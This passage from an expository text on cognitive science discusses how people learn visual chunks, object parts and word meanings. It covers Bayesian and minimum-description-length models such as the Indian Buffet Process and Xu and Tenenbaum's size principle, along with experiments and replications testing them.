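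Movement also affects learning. Garber and Fiser turned the basic task into a large field of shapes that slid past a 3 × 3 window one row or column at a time. People scored 56.7% with smooth movement, 53.4% when they saw the same still frames in the same order without the animation, and 52.3% when the frames came in random order. The Bayesian chunk learner treats every scene as an independent draw, so frame order should not affect what it learns.

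In a further experiment, a strip covered the middle row or column of the window. Some pairs of shapes lay along the direction of movement. Their two shapes were never visible side by side when the field stood still, but they passed through the same place one after the other. Other pairs lay across the direction of movement, and their shapes always appeared together. People learned the pairs that lay along the movement, scoring 58.2%, but showed no learning of the others, scoring 48.6%. Both options in each trial had the same orientation, so a preference for one orientation can't explain the difference. If people had learned by counting which shapes were visible together, the result would have been the opposite. Garber and Fiser conclude that people interpret the movement and the strip, and infer an arrangement that would explain what they see.

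People also pick up regularities that hold across chunks. In *Structure transfer and consolidation in visual implicit learning* (2025), Garber and Fiser trained people on scenes in which every pair had the same orientation, and then replaced all the shapes with new ones. According to Tabas and colleagues, people who had learned the first set well learned new pairs more easily when they had the familiar orientation. Those who had learned it less well did better at first with the other orientation, but after a night's sleep they too did better with the familiar one. Such a regularity shortens the inventory, since a learner can state the orientation once instead of repeating it for every pair. The 2008 model can't use this regularity because it describes each chunk separately, so in this respect people find a more compact description than the model does.

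## Learning whether an object has parts

In the scene experiments, the black shapes were already separate, and people only had to learn which ones belonged together. Most objects are not divided this way. A person could see a mug as a single thing, or as a cylinder and a handle. Austerweil and Griffiths (2011), in *A rational model of the effects of distributional information on feature learning*, examined how the other objects a person has seen affect this choice. They use "part" for a piece of the object itself and "feature" for a unit in the learner's description of it, so a feature may correspond to one part or to a whole object.

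### How the model finds features

The model receives only pixels. Each row of a matrix X is one object's picture, and the model looks for two smaller matrices whose product approximates it:

X ≈ ZY

Each row of Z lists which features one object has, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Each row of Y is the picture of one feature. Overlaying the pictures of an object's features should reproduce the object. For black-and-white pictures, a pixel is on with probability 0.99 if any of the object's features includes it and 0.01 if none does, so the model tolerates some noise.

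Many pairs of matrices give the same product, so the model also needs a prior. The prior can't fix the number of features in advance, because the model has to learn that number. Griffiths and Ghahramani (2011), in *The Indian Buffet Process*, describe a prior that sets no upper limit. They picture objects as customers at a buffet and features as its infinitely many dishes. The first customer takes a random number of dishes, α on average. Customer i then takes each previously chosen dish with probability m/i, where m is the number of earlier customers who took it, and adds α/i new dishes on average.

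Popular features therefore spread to new objects, while new features become rarer. With α = 2, the expected number of features is about 4 for four objects and 7 for sixteen. The probability of a particular matrix is

P(Z) = (α^K / ∏ K_h!) × exp(−αH_N) × ∏ (N − m_k)! (m_k − 1)! / N!

Here N is the number of objects, K is the number of features in use, and m_k is the number of objects that have feature k. H_N is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, and K_h is the number of features that belong to exactly the set h of objects. The order of the objects makes no difference.

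The feature pictures have a prior too. Each pixel in them is on with probability 0.1, so an "on" pixel takes 3.3 bits to encode and a blank one takes 0.15.

### Wholes and parts in a small matrix

Suppose each picture has six pixels, with part a filling the first three and part b the last three. Two sets of four objects contain each part equally often but combine them differently.

| Object | Parts always together | Parts vary independently |
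|---|---|---|
| 1 | 111 111 | 111 111 |
| 2 | 111 111 | 111 000 |
| 3 | 000 000 | 000 111 |
| 4 | 000 000 | 000 000 |

With α = 2, the value Austerweil and Griffiths used, the priors give the following description lengths. These lengths leave out the term exp(−αH_N), which is the same in every row.

| Set | Features stored | Bits for Z | Bits for Y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Together | ab | 2.6 | 19.9 | 22.5 |
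| Together | a, b | 6.2 | 20.8 | 27.0 |
| Independent | a, b | 5.2 | 20.8 | 26.0 |
| Independent | ab, a, b | 3.0 | 40.8 | 43.8 |

All four descriptions reproduce their pictures equally well, so only the priors matter. When the parts always appear together, storing them as one feature saves 4.5 bits, which corresponds to odds of about 23 to 1. When they vary independently, storing them separately saves 17.8 bits, or odds of more than 200,000 to 1. The second saving comes from Y, because a learner who stores whole objects has to draw each part twice. The buffet prior alone slightly favours whole objects in that case.

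The pictures in the experiments each had 12,556 pixels. At 0.15 bits per blank pixel, even an empty feature picture takes about 1,900 bits to encode, while the buffet prior adds less than 16 bits for a feature that eight of sixteen objects share. Most of the model's penalty for an extra feature therefore comes from the prior on pictures, which may explain why Austerweil and Griffiths found that changing α had little effect on the result.

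### Four experiments

The experiments tested whether people would treat the same four objects differently depending on what else they saw. Each object combined three of six possible parts, so twenty different objects were possible. In the correlated condition, people saw four copies of each of four objects. In the independent condition, they saw sixteen different objects, including those four. Every part appeared eight times in each condition, so the parts were equally familiar.

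In the first experiment, the parts were lines and curves attached to a shared trapezoid. The researchers told 28 students that a Mars rover had found the images on the walls of a cave. The students laid out sixteen cards, studied them for up to ten minutes and rated from 0 to 10 how likely the rover was to find other images in the cave. The cards stayed on the table throughout, so the students did not have to rely on memory.

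The important comparison is between objects the students had seen and new combinations of the same parts. Someone who stores whole objects should find the new combinations surprising, because they have no way to build them, while someone who stores the parts should expect them as much as the old ones.

The second experiment correlated different parts and gave each copy its own random specks, since the copies in the first experiment all had the same ones. The third used realistic grey images of "Martian tools", which were spheres with small bumps at three of six positions. The fourth replaced the parts with facts about fossil animals, such as "lays eggs", "moves fast" and "has scaly skin". In the table, t is the average difference between ratings of seen and unseen objects, divided by its standard error. Values above about 2 are unlikely to occur by chance.

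| Experiment | People | Correlated: seen against unseen | Independent: seen against unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Line drawings | 28 | t = 8.32 | t = −0.09 |
| 2. Line drawings, other parts correlated | 28 | t = 5.29 | t = 0.60 |
| 3. Grey 3D images | 98 | t = 3.55 | t = 1.16 |
| 4. Facts about animals | 28 | t = 3.49 | t = 1.72 |

People in the correlated condition rated the seen objects higher every time, while people in the independent condition showed no significant preference. Three of the experiments had only fourteen people per condition, so a non-significant result is weak evidence that the two ratings were equal. In the fourth experiment, both groups seem to have preferred the seen animals, though the correlated group's preference was stronger. But the model mainly predicts that the pattern of ratings will differ between the two conditions, and it differed significantly in all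 four experiments.

The first two experiments also included images made from the same lines cut up into different parts. The independent group did not rate these images higher than the correlated group did, although it should have if it had simply come to expect more variety.

In the first experiment, the independent group rated the unseen objects higher than the correlated group did, but the second experiment did not detect this difference. Austerweil and Griffiths attribute this to one unseen image that happened to resemble an image in the correlated set. Their earlier report, *The effect of distributional information on feature learning* (2009), pools the data from the 56 people in both experiments and shows a clear difference (t = 3.05).

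The model's probabilities follow the same pattern as people's ratings but are far more extreme. To compare the two, Austerweil and Griffiths raised the model's probabilities for the line drawings to a power of about 0.0016, which shrinks an advantage of 1,000 bits to less than 2.

### Why standard statistical methods do worse

Principal component analysis (PCA) also describes a set of pictures with a small number of components. It finds the directions in which the pictures vary most, using only how pairs of pixels vary together. That loses the essential information in the correlated condition, where the six parts form three pairs and each object has exactly one part from each pair. Two parts from different pairs appear together in a quarter of the objects, as they would if they were independent.

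Picking one part from each pair gives eight possible objects, but only four appear. Those four can't be identified from pairs of parts, because the regularity involves three parts at a time. PCA found the three either/or contrasts, and with these it could rebuild the four objects that never appeared as well as the four that did. The associative learner failed in a similar way in the scene experiment with balanced pairs.

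Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for statistically independent components, which seems closer to what the task requires. On the correlated set, it found contrasts much like those of PCA. On the independent set, it recovered some of the true parts but also picked up slight negative correlations between others. These correlations arise because every object has exactly three parts, so having one part makes each of the others a little less likely. One of ICA's components treated two parts as opposites, so ICA scored unseen objects with both parts as odd, while people did not find them odd.

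The correlations between the models' predictions and people's ratings are less decisive than these qualitative failures. Across the two conditions of the first two experiments, the correlations ranged from 0.85 to 0.98 for the feature-learning model, 0.80 to 0.98 for PCA, and 0.78 to 0.98 for ICA. Each correlation is based on twelve test images, and in one condition PCA did very slightly better than the feature-learning model.

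### Expecting combinations or seeing wholes

The ratings show which combinations people expect, which may differ from how they see the objects. Someone in the correlated condition could see all six parts separately and still notice that only four combinations account for all sixteen cards. The experiment with animal facts makes this explanation plausible. Each fact was on its own line of the card, so people had little reason to merge the facts into one unit, yet the effect still appeared. Austerweil and Griffiths acknowledge that participants may have changed how much attention they gave to existing features without forming new ones.

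Visual search provides more direct evidence of a change in perception. In a 1997 experiment by Shiffrin and Lightfoot, people looked for one of four objects among the other three. The objects had the same part structure as the correlated set. After about 20 days of training, extra distractors barely slowed the search, an effect called "pop-out". This usually happens only when a target differs from the distractors in a single feature, so people had apparently come to see each object as a unit. The advantage did not carry over to new objects made from the same parts. The model also stores each of the original four objects whole, but it does not explain why perception took weeks to change when ratings changed within minutes.

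### The parts people name

The way people describe an object also shows how they divide it into parts. In *Identifying concept libraries from language about object structure*, Wong, McCarthy and colleagues (2022) used a computer program to generate 2,000 objects, half of them line drawings (nuts and bolts, vehicles, gadgets and furniture) and half block towers (bridges, cities, houses and castles). Each of 465 people wrote step-by-step instructions for drawing or building ten objects of one kind. People used more words for more complex objects, and they chose words to suit the kind of object, so the same circle might be called a knob on a dresser and a wheel on a vehicle.

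To find out which parts people had in mind, Wong and colleagues wrote each object as a short computer program and compared four libraries of building blocks. For nuts and bolts, the smallest library contained only basic elements such as lines and circles. Each larger library kept everything in the smaller ones, with the second adding polygons, the third rings of shapes, and the fourth nearly complete objects. The researchers then trained a translation model to learn which words went with which program components, and tested how well it predicted new descriptions using each library.

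The cost they gave each library L was

C(L) = number of concepts in L + average length of the programs written with L

The combined size of the library and the programs was smallest for one of the two middle libraries, because programs are long when the library has too few concepts, and the library itself is large when it has too many. For most of the eight kinds of object, the libraries with the smallest combined size were also among the best at predicting people's words. People tended to name parts such as wheels and windows, which are larger than single lines but recur in many objects.

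This formula trades vocabulary size against description length, but it uses the average length of the 250 programs for each kind of object, where a two-part code would use their total length. Suppose a new concept adds one unit to the vocabulary size and shortens every tenth program by one unit. The average saving is only 0.1, so under the formula the learner should reject the concept. Under a two-part code the saving is 25, so the learner should accept it. The formula also adds the same amount for every concept, however complicated its definition. A real MDL analysis would therefore favour larger vocabularies in some cases, and might not match people's words as well.

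The study also can't show that people worked out these parts during the task. English already had the words "wheel" and "drawer", which may be useful because generations of speakers needed to talk about such things. The participants may only have picked the most suitable words available.

### Building new concepts from given parts

Zhou, Feinman and Lake (2024), in *Compositional diversity in visual concept learning*, gave people a fixed set of parts and studied how they used them. On each trial, people saw four angular shapes and a few "alien figures" that combined them. The figures all had the same made-up name, and people judged whether other figures should have that name too. The analysis covered the 77 of 100 participants who passed attention checks.

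The model treats each possible concept as a program that generates figures. One program might produce a particular arrangement of two shapes, another any figure that contains a certain shape, and a third any figure made of two identical shapes. A program's prior probability is the product of the probabilities of the steps in writing it, so longer programs tend to be less probable. To compute the likelihood, the model assumes that examples are drawn at random from the figures a program can produce. If one program allows 16 figures and another allows 4, each example takes 4 bits under the first and 2 under the second. After three examples, the narrower program gives the shorter total description if it is less than 6 bits longer than the other program.

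The model balances a program's length against how precisely the program predicts the examples. It doesn't weigh the size of its vocabulary, because it is given the shapes. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a future version could store useful subprograms and reuse them, as some machine learning systems already do.

The model's predictions correlated with people's judgements at 0.90 on average. When the model could not define a concept by a required shape, the correlation fell to 0.81. Without variables, which are needed for a concept like "two of the same shape", it fell to 0.84. A model that compared figures by their similarity in an image-recognition network reached 0.58. These results are stronger evidence that people use structured descriptions than that they prefer short ones. The researchers estimated the probabilities of several important steps, and the overall strength of the prior,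 from people's answers, so those answers determined much of what counted as simple.

People's expectations were strong. For one of those estimates, the model needed a probability of 0.999 that a concept would include all rotations of a figure. Three examples in the same orientation are evidence against this, because they are 64 times as probable if the concept includes only that orientation out of the four possible, but people still accepted rotated figures.

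In a second experiment, people made a new figure for each concept. Zhou and colleagues analysed the responses of the 88 people who did more than copy the examples. When the examples showed a figure in three of its four orientations, people often made the fourth, as if completing a set. They did this 59% of the time when the examples left an obvious gap. The model does not favour the missing figure, because it treats each example as an independent draw. A version with neural networks predicted people's figures better, partly because its training data included artificial examples of this habit.

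### Contour, function and prior knowledge

Co-occurrence is only one influence on how people divide objects into parts. People also tend to split a shape where its outline changes between bulging out and curving in, and they use what they know about an object's purpose and about parts that were useful before. The categories they learn also affect which parts they see. In 1994, Pevtzow and Goldstone taught two groups to sort the same four objects in different ways. People who learned to group objects A and B came to treat the piece those two shared as a part, while people who learned to group A with C did the same with the piece shared by A and C.

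These influences can't explain the main result of Austerweil and Griffiths, because the four critical objects had the same outlines in both conditions, and the animal facts had no outlines. But the researchers designed the line drawings so that every combination of parts looked about equally natural. The experiments therefore show that co-occurrence matters when other cues are weak, but not how much it matters when an object has an obvious joint.

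A Bayesian model can include such cues in its prior. In the original model, every pixel of a feature picture is independent of its neighbours, and some of the features it found had speckled holes. Austerweil and Griffiths removed the holes by using a prior that expects neighbouring pixels to match. Under this prior, a connected shape has a shorter description than a scattered one. A researcher could explain almost any division after the fact by choosing a suitable prior, but the revised model makes a testable prediction that people should need stronger evidence of independence before they store a scattered set of pixels as a separate feature. Austerweil and Griffiths left that test for future work.

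Zhou and colleagues found signs of a similar preference in their data. When the piece shared by all the examples formed a rectangle, people kept it in their new figures more often than when it had an irregular outline. Their model did not capture this difference because it encodes which shapes are present and how they join, but not how regular the result looks.

Function is harder to account for, because images don't show it. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a "breakfast machine" that combines a toaster oven, a griddle and a coffee maker. If all such machines looked alike, a learner who wanted only the shortest description of their appearance would store the machine as a single unit. But someone who used it to make coffee and never toast would have a good reason to divide it into parts.

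## Learning a word from one or three examples

People who can divide a scene into objects, and objects into parts, still have to learn which of these a word refers to. If a child sees a Dalmatian called Max and hears someone say "dog", the word could mean Max alone, all Dalmatians, all dogs, all animals, spotted things, running things, or even all dogs plus the Lone Ranger's horse. Word learning is therefore another case of the problem of induction, yet children often make a sensible guess after hearing a word once or twice. Psychologists call this fast mapping.

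### What children remember of a new word

The term became widely known through Carey and Bartlett's experiment in *Acquiring a Single New Word* (1978). To copy the casual way children usually meet new words, they asked nursery-school teachers to use one in an ordinary request. While setting up for snacks, for example, a teacher would point to two trays, one red and one olive green, and ask a child for "the chromium one", adding "not the red one". The child could fetch the right tray without paying attention to the new word.

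Seven to ten days later, a researcher showed 19 three-year-olds nine colours and asked for the chromium one. Eight of them chose olive. But six of 20 children who had never heard the word also chose olive, probably because it looked odd among the other colours, so the difference could easily be due to chance. About ten weeks after the first exposure, the teachers used the word twice more. In the next test, ten of the 19 chose olive, but the difference from the control group fell just short of statistical significance.

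Other tests showed that many children had learned something, though rarely the whole meaning. Some took "chromium" to be another word for green. Others seemed to know that olive had a name of its own but couldn't recall it. Only one child could produce the word, choose the right colour for it and say that it was a colour word, while eight had apparently learned nothing. Carey and Bartlett therefore distinguished fast mapping from a much slower "extended mapping", in which a child learns a word's full meaning.

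The guess also depends on what a child already knows. Children who knew nine or more colour words did no better with "chromium" than children who knew four or fewer, but nearly all of them knew at least one. In an experiment by Rice that Carey and Bartlett cite, children of the same age who knew no colour words needed 85 trials on average to learn to call red objects "red".

Later accounts often make the chromium result sound stronger than it was. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, write that about half of the children remembered what the word referred to about five weeks later. Swingley (2010), in *Fast Mapping and Slow Mapping in Children's Word Learning*, points out that fewer than one child in ten seemed to have linked the word to olive. He adds that researchers later made the task easier by teaching words more explicitly, testing children sooner, giving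 them only two options and mostly using names for objects or simple actions. Spiegel and Halberda (2011), in *Rapid fast-mapping abilities in 2-year-olds*, note that in some experiments the right object was the only one present.

Children who choose the right object for a new name may soon forget the name. In *Fast mapping but poor retention by 24-month-old infants*, Horst and Samuelson (2008) showed two-year-olds familiar objects alongside unfamiliar ones and asked for the unfamiliar ones by new names. The children were very good at choosing the right object but very poor at remembering the names five minutes later. They remembered some of the names when the experimenter had also named the objects directly.

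In tasks like this, children can find the right object by assuming that each thing has only one name, which is called mutual exclusivity. A child who knows "cup" and "ball" will then take "fep" to mean the third object on the table. Mather and Lindsay (2025), in *How Well Do Children Remember Fast-Mapped Words?*, combined the results of many such experiments. They found a large effect for choosing the object and a smaller one for remembering its name, and the smaller effect shrank substantially when they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Bredemann and Vlach (2021), in *Where's the Advantage?*, found that children and adults forgot words learned through mutual exclusivity faster than words they had matched to objects in other ways.

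Children remember new words better when they are older and when they are taught better. In *Do Children (and Adults) Benefit From a Prediction Error Boost*, five- and six-year-olds who had picked the unfamiliar object for a new word picked it again about half the time or slightly more, compared with 33% for guessing. *Remembering New Words* describes an experiment by Vlach and Sandhofer in which about 10% of three-year-olds remembered a new word after a month. When the experimenter shook the object, repeated its name and had the children say it, just over 60% remembered.

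Choosing an object and remembering its name are therefore partly separate abilities, and neither determines what else the word applies to. A child might remember for years that Max is a "fep" without knowing whether a poodle is one too. Xu and Tenenbaum's model deals with how people make that judgment. Their experiments tested people right after the examples, so the results give little evidence about what people would remember a week later.

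### Candidate meanings and the size principle

Dalmatian, dog and animal are nested categories. Psychologists call the narrow one subordinate, the everyday one basic-level and the broad one superordinate. A single Dalmatian called a fep belongs to all three. If the next two feps are also Dalmatians, most people start to suspect that the word means Dalmatian, because it would be a suspicious coincidence if "fep" meant dog and the first three all happened to be Dalmatians.

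This inference is hard to explain by elimination, because three Dalmatians rule out no more categories than one does. Correlations between words and features don't explain it either, because the features that all dogs share are present every time the word is used, just as spots are.

Xu and Tenenbaum built their model in three steps, starting with a list of candidate meanings. They asked 22 adults to rate how similar pairs of animals, vegetables and vehicles were, from 1 to 9. A standard clustering method then grouped the most similar objects and merged those groups into larger ones to form a tree. Each cluster in the tree is a possible meaning, except for two that Xu and Tenenbaum removed because they only separated near-identical objects. The tree had clusters for dogs, peppers, trucks and mammals, and a less expected one that combined the trucks with a long yellow school bus.

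The next step gives each cluster h a prior. The height of a cluster in the tree is the average dissimilarity of its members, and the prior depends on how far the cluster lies below the next larger one:

P(h) ∝ height(parent of h) − height(h)

A cluster gets a high prior if its members are much more like one another than like anything outside it. In the tree, dogs scored 0.131, while a cluster consisting mainly of dogs with a lot of white on them scored only 0.023, so stating the meaning "dogs" takes about 2.5 fewer bits. The code for "dogs" is shorter because dogs form a more distinctive group, not because the word has a simpler definition.

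The last ingredient is the likelihood, which comes from strong sampling, the assumption that examples of a word are drawn at random from the things it covers. If a meaning covers K things, each of them has a 1/K chance of being the next example. For n examples X that all fit the meaning, the likelihood is

P(X|h) = (1 / size(h))ⁿ

If any example falls outside a category, that category's likelihood is zero. Among the categories that contain all the examples, smaller ones give each example a higher probability, and this advantage multiplies with every example. Xu and Tenenbaum call this the size principle. They couldn't know how many dogs or vegetables a learner has in mind, so they used a cluster's height, plus a small constant, as a stand-in for its size.

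Suppose "dog" covers four times as many things as "Dalmatian" and has eight times the prior probability. The first Dalmatian is four times as probable under the narrow meaning, so the odds in favour of "dog" fall from 8:1 to 2:1. Each further Dalmatian shifts the odds by the same factor, and after three examples in all they are 8:1 in favour of "Dalmatian".

"Dog" takes 3 fewer bits to state because its prior is higher. But each example takes 2 more bits to pick out, because the category is four times as large.

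| Dalmatians seen | Bits saved by stating "dog" | Extra bits for the examples under "dog" | Odds, dog to Dalmatian | Probability that a poodle is a fep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 1 to 8 | 11% |

The same kind of saving lets a child drop an over-general rule of grammar, as in the earlier example of contractions.

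The last column of the table comes from averaging over meanings. The probability that the word applies to a new object is the sum of the posterior probabilities of all the meanings that include it. If "animal" is a third candidate, with the same prior as "dog" and four times as many members, then after one Dalmatian the probability of being a fep is 71% for another breed of dog and 14% for a cat. After three Dalmatians, these probabilities fall to 11% and 0.2%. If the three examples are different breeds of dog instead, the probability is 100% for other dogs and 1.5% for a cat. Generalization is therefore graded after one example and nearly all-or-none after three.

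The size principle would be useless without a prior that excludes most meanings. The tree was built from 39 objects, which can form 2³⁹ different groups. If all these groups were equally probable beforehand, each would take 39 bits to state and only size would matter. The best meaning would then always be just the examples themselves, and the learner would never apply a word to anything new. A tree of 39 objects contains at most 38 clusters, so even with equal priors a learner could state one in little more than 5 bits. Most of the model's help to a learner comes from this short list.

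### Three experiments with Mr. Frog

Xu and Tenenbaum tested the model by teaching people made-up words. In the first experiment, the 22 adults who supplied the similarity ratings helped a puppet who spoke another language. They saw photographs of one or three objects with a name such as "fep" and picked the other feps from 24 test objects. The three examples could be nearly identical (three Dalmatians), from one everyday category (a Dalmatian, a terrier and a mutt) or more varied (a Dalmatian, a toucan and a pig). Each person did three trials with one example, then nine with three examples.

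The second experiment used real toys and 36 children aged three and four. The children had to search an array of 24 toys for everything Mr. Frog wanted. Each child saw either one or three examples of each word.

The third experiment, with another 36 children, differed in two ways. An experimenter held up ten objects one at a time and asked whether each was a fep, so that no child could stop after choosing a few toys. She also named the single example three times, putting it down and picking it up between namings. Children in both groups therefore heard the word three times, and only the number of different objects differed between the groups.

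The first percentage in the table is how often people accepted objects that matched the examples only at the basic level (other dogs). The second is for objects that matched only at the superordinate level (other animals).

| Examples | Adults | Children, Experiment 2 | Children, Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 76 / 9 | 31 / 3 | 40 / 17 |
| Three from one subordinate category | 16 / 1 | 13 / 3 | 6 / 0 |
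| Three from one basic-level category | 91 / 4 | 47 / 15 | 75 / 8 |
| Three from one superordinate category | 91 / 87 | 53 / 43 | 88 / 62 |

Adults behaved much as the model predicts. After seeing one Dalmatian labeled with a new word, they usually applied the word to other dogs. They rarely did so after seeing three Dalmatians, but after three dogs of different breeds they did so even more often than after one Dalmatian. The narrowing after three Dalmatians, called the suspicious coincidence effect, is the main finding, although critics attribute it partly to memory and attention.

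The results of the second experiment were weaker. Acceptance of basic-level matches fell from 31% to 13% after three nearly identical examples, but the rise to 47% after three varied ones was not significant. Xu and Tenenbaum suggest that choosing freely among 24 toys was too demanding. The toys may also have been a problem, because the Dalmatians came from a line based on a popular animated film and especially interested some children, while the green peppers differed from other peppers only in colour. The third experiment used terriers and chilli peppers instead.

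With those changes, the children's answers came closer to the adults'. The children accepted 40% of basic-level matches when the experimenter had named one object three times, but only 6% when she had named three similar objects once each. In both cases they had heard the word three times while seeing almost the same thing. A learner who only counted such pairings would have no reason to treat the two cases differently. Under strong sampling, however, one object counts as a single draw no matter how often someone names it.

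Children still extended a word from one object to its basic-level category much less often than adults did. Adults may do this so often because of their experience with how people talk, since adults asked to name an object almost always give its basic-level name. Children were also less willing to extend a word to a whole superordinate category. They may not yet have had a stable category of vehicles or vegetables, or they may have grouped the toys by broad visual similarity.

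All the objects were familiar, so some children might have translated "fep" into a word they already knew, but this can't easily explain the whole pattern. Some of the narrow categories, such as yellow trucks, have no everyday name, and an earlier study by Waxman found that only about half of a group of four-year-olds knew the word "animal".

### How well the model fits

Xu and Tenenbaum compared the model's predictions with the average percentages for each kind of example and each level of match. For the adults, the correlation was 0.89. The model extended words to basic-level matches too rarely after one example, and to superordinate matches too often after three different dogs. Multiplying the prior probability of each of the three basic-level categories (dogs, peppers and trucks) by ten corrected these errors and raised the correlation to 0.99. This change shortens the code for each of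 those meanings by about 3.3 bits. For the children in the third experiment, the correlation was 0.91 without this basic-level bias and 0.89 with it.

These correlations are less impressive than they look. Each group has only twelve averages, and many are close to 0% or 100%, so even a crude model can score well. For example, a learner who follows the subset principle always chooses the narrowest category that contains the examples. Applied to the intended categories, this rule would correlate with the adults' averages at about 0.89 and with the children's at about 0.94. Yet after seeing a single Dalmatian, this learner would never call another kind of dog a fep, while adults did so 76% of the time and children 40%.

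The model's fit to the adults' choices also benefits from how Xu and Tenenbaum collected the similarity ratings. The same adults gave the ratings after learning the words, and were told to base them on the features that had mattered in their choices. The tree of candidate meanings was built from these ratings, so it isn't fully independent of the choices it helps to predict. The tests with children don't have this problem, because the model used the adults' tree.

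The pattern of errors is more informative than the correlations. Xu and Tenenbaum removed parts of the model one at a time and also tried several simple rivals:

| Learner | After one example | After three similar examples |
|---|---|---|
| Full Bayesian model | Graded | Narrows |
| No size principle | Graded | Doesn't narrow |
| Only the most probable meaning | All or nothing | Narrows |
| Similarity to the examples | Graded | Doesn't narrow |
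| Hebbian network | Graded | Doesn't narrow |
| Subset principle | Too narrow | Stays narrow |

The Hebbian network fails because every Dalmatian activates its "dog" and "animal" units as well as its "Dalmatian" unit, so all three become linked to the new word. Xu and Tenenbaum accept that a modified network could favour narrower features and behave more like their model. They chose the competing models as simple examples of broad approaches, and no one had proposed these exact versions as theories of word learning. The comparison shows that a successful model needs something like the size principle, which a sufficiently elaborate associative model might have.

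The evidence for averaging over meanings is weaker. A learner who commits to the most probable meaning, as in two-part MDL, would accept all other dogs both after one Dalmatian and after three different dogs. The adults' average acceptance rose from 76% in the first case to 91% in the second. But as in the two-shape example, an average over people who each commit to one hypothesis can also look graded, and here it would rise once varied examples ruled out the narrow meaning. To tell the two accounts apart, researchers would need to examine how consistently each person answered.

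The size principle also applies to categories that overlap without being nested. Prasada, Ferenz and Haskell showed people solid objects made of unfamiliar materials and asked whether they would call one "a blicket", which suggests a kind of object, or "some blicket", which suggests a material. People tended to choose "some blicket" when they saw a single object with a complex, irregular shape, but switched to "a blicket" when they saw several essentially identical ones. If "blicket" named a material, it would be a strong coincidence for every sample to have the same odd shape.

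Xu and Tenenbaum show how their approach could produce this switch, but they have to assume that irregularly shaped kinds have a low prior and that categories of shape are effectively smaller than categories of material. They give reasons for both assumptions, such as the frequencies of English words. Still, they applied the model to this result after it was known, so the result supports the model less than a successful prediction would.

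### Who chose the examples

Three Dalmatians are a suspicious coincidence only if the speaker might have chosen other dogs. Suppose the teacher calls one Dalmatian a fep and asks the learner to find two more feps. The learner cautiously picks two other Dalmatians, and the teacher confirms that both are feps. The learner chose them without knowing what the word means, so their similarity is no evidence of how broad the word is.

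In the earlier example, the size principle would then apply only to the Dalmatian that the teacher chose, so the odds would stay at 2 to 1 in favour of "dog" instead of shifting to 8 to 1 against it. The coding version gives the same result, because someone who already knows which objects the learner picked needs to encode only the teacher's answers, and both meanings predict "yes" to each.

Xu and Tenenbaum tested this prediction in a separate 2007 study with new, computer-drawn objects. In one condition the teacher chose all three examples, and in the other the learner chose the last two. Children got a sticker if both of their choices were right. Adults and preschool children restricted the word to the narrow category when the teacher chose all the examples, but extended it to the broader one when they chose the last two themselves. Theories based on elimination or association don't predict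 this difference, because the named objects were essentially the same in both conditions.

The study had only 14 adults and 24 children. Lewis and Frank (2016) repeated the adult version five times, with changes along the way, in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*. The table gives the difference between the two conditions as d, a standard scale on which 0.5 counts as a medium effect.

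| Experiment | People analysed | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, adults | 14 | 1.49 |
| Original, children | 24 | 1.21 |
| Replication 1, online | 195 | 0.17 |
| Replication 2, online, with a picture of the teacher | 90 | 0.33 |
| Replication 3, in person | 31 | 0.45 |
| Replication 4, online, with less varied objects | 140 | 0.59 |
| Replication 5, same design as 4 | 347 | 0.71 |

All five replications found a difference in the predicted direction, but only the last two were statistically significant. Lewis and Frank had fixed the sample size of the fifth replication in advance. Combining all seven results gave an effect of 0.53, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.28 to 0.78, so the effect seems to be real but only about a third of the original estimate for adults.

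The exact size of the effect may not be reliable. Lewis and Frank excluded roughly a third of the people they tested online, many because their answers fitted neither the narrow nor the broad category. They also excluded people in the learner condition who had picked objects from outside the narrow category. The teacher condition had no equivalent step, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than who chose the examples.

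The objects may matter too, since the effect was largest in the experiments where members of each narrow category looked most alike, which makes the category more distinctive. But Lewis and Frank warn against reading much into comparisons between experiments. The fourth and fifth replications had the same design, but their results differed by 0.12.

The size of the effect also matters for the model. An effect of 0.53 means that the odds of choosing the broader category are about 2.6 times as high when the learner picks the examples as when the teacher does. In the first replication, each broad category on the screen had 15 objects and each narrow one had 5. If a learner used those numbers as the category sizes, two extra examples from the teacher should change the odds by a factor of 3 × 3, or 9. If people's answers simply followed these probabilities, the effect would be about 1.2. The original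 results were close to that, but the combined estimate is less than half of it.

Xu and Tenenbaum's theory doesn't specify how large the effect should be, so the gap doesn't refute it. People may judge the categories to be closer in size than the display suggests, or only some people may consider who chose the examples. Lewis and Frank cite work by Navarro, Dry and Lee, who found that people differ widely in how strongly they assume that examples come from the category in question.

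Experiments with quite different tasks support the general idea. In a study by Bonawitz and colleagues, children discovered fewer additional functions of a toy when a knowledgeable teacher demonstrated one function than when someone revealed it by accident. A teacher who knew of other functions would probably have shown them, so the children had reason to think there were none.

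## The dispute over why three examples narrow a word's meaning

Xu and Tenenbaum explain the suspicious coincidence effect as reasoning about samples, but memory and attention might produce the same behaviour. People who see three Dalmatians side by side can easily notice their spots, and may then look for spots when choosing more feps.

The Bayesian explanation assumes a suitable set of candidate meanings (the hypothesis space), strong sampling, the size principle, and a learner who weighs all the candidates against one another. Since 2011, experiments have challenged each of these assumptions, with very different degrees of success.

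### Examples shown one at a time

In the experiments that found the effect, people could see all the examples together. Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011) argued that this makes it easy to compare the examples in detail, whereas people outside the laboratory usually meet examples of a word at different times and places. They repeated the adult experiment on a computer in three versions, with 19 or 20 people in each.

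In the first version, three similar examples appeared together. In the second, each appeared alone for one second, in its own position on the screen, and the sequence repeated until the person finished choosing. The third version showed six examples one at a time in the same position, which makes small differences between pictures easier to notice. The table gives the percentage of basic-level matches people accepted, such as other breeds of dog when the examples were Dalmatians.

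| Version | After one example | After several similar examples |
|---|---|---|
| Three together | 48 | 11 |
| Three, one at a time | 31 | 53 |
| Six, one at a time | 40 | 52 |

The first version reproduced the original effect. In the second version the effect reversed, so people took the word more broadly after three examples than after one. With six examples there was no significant difference.

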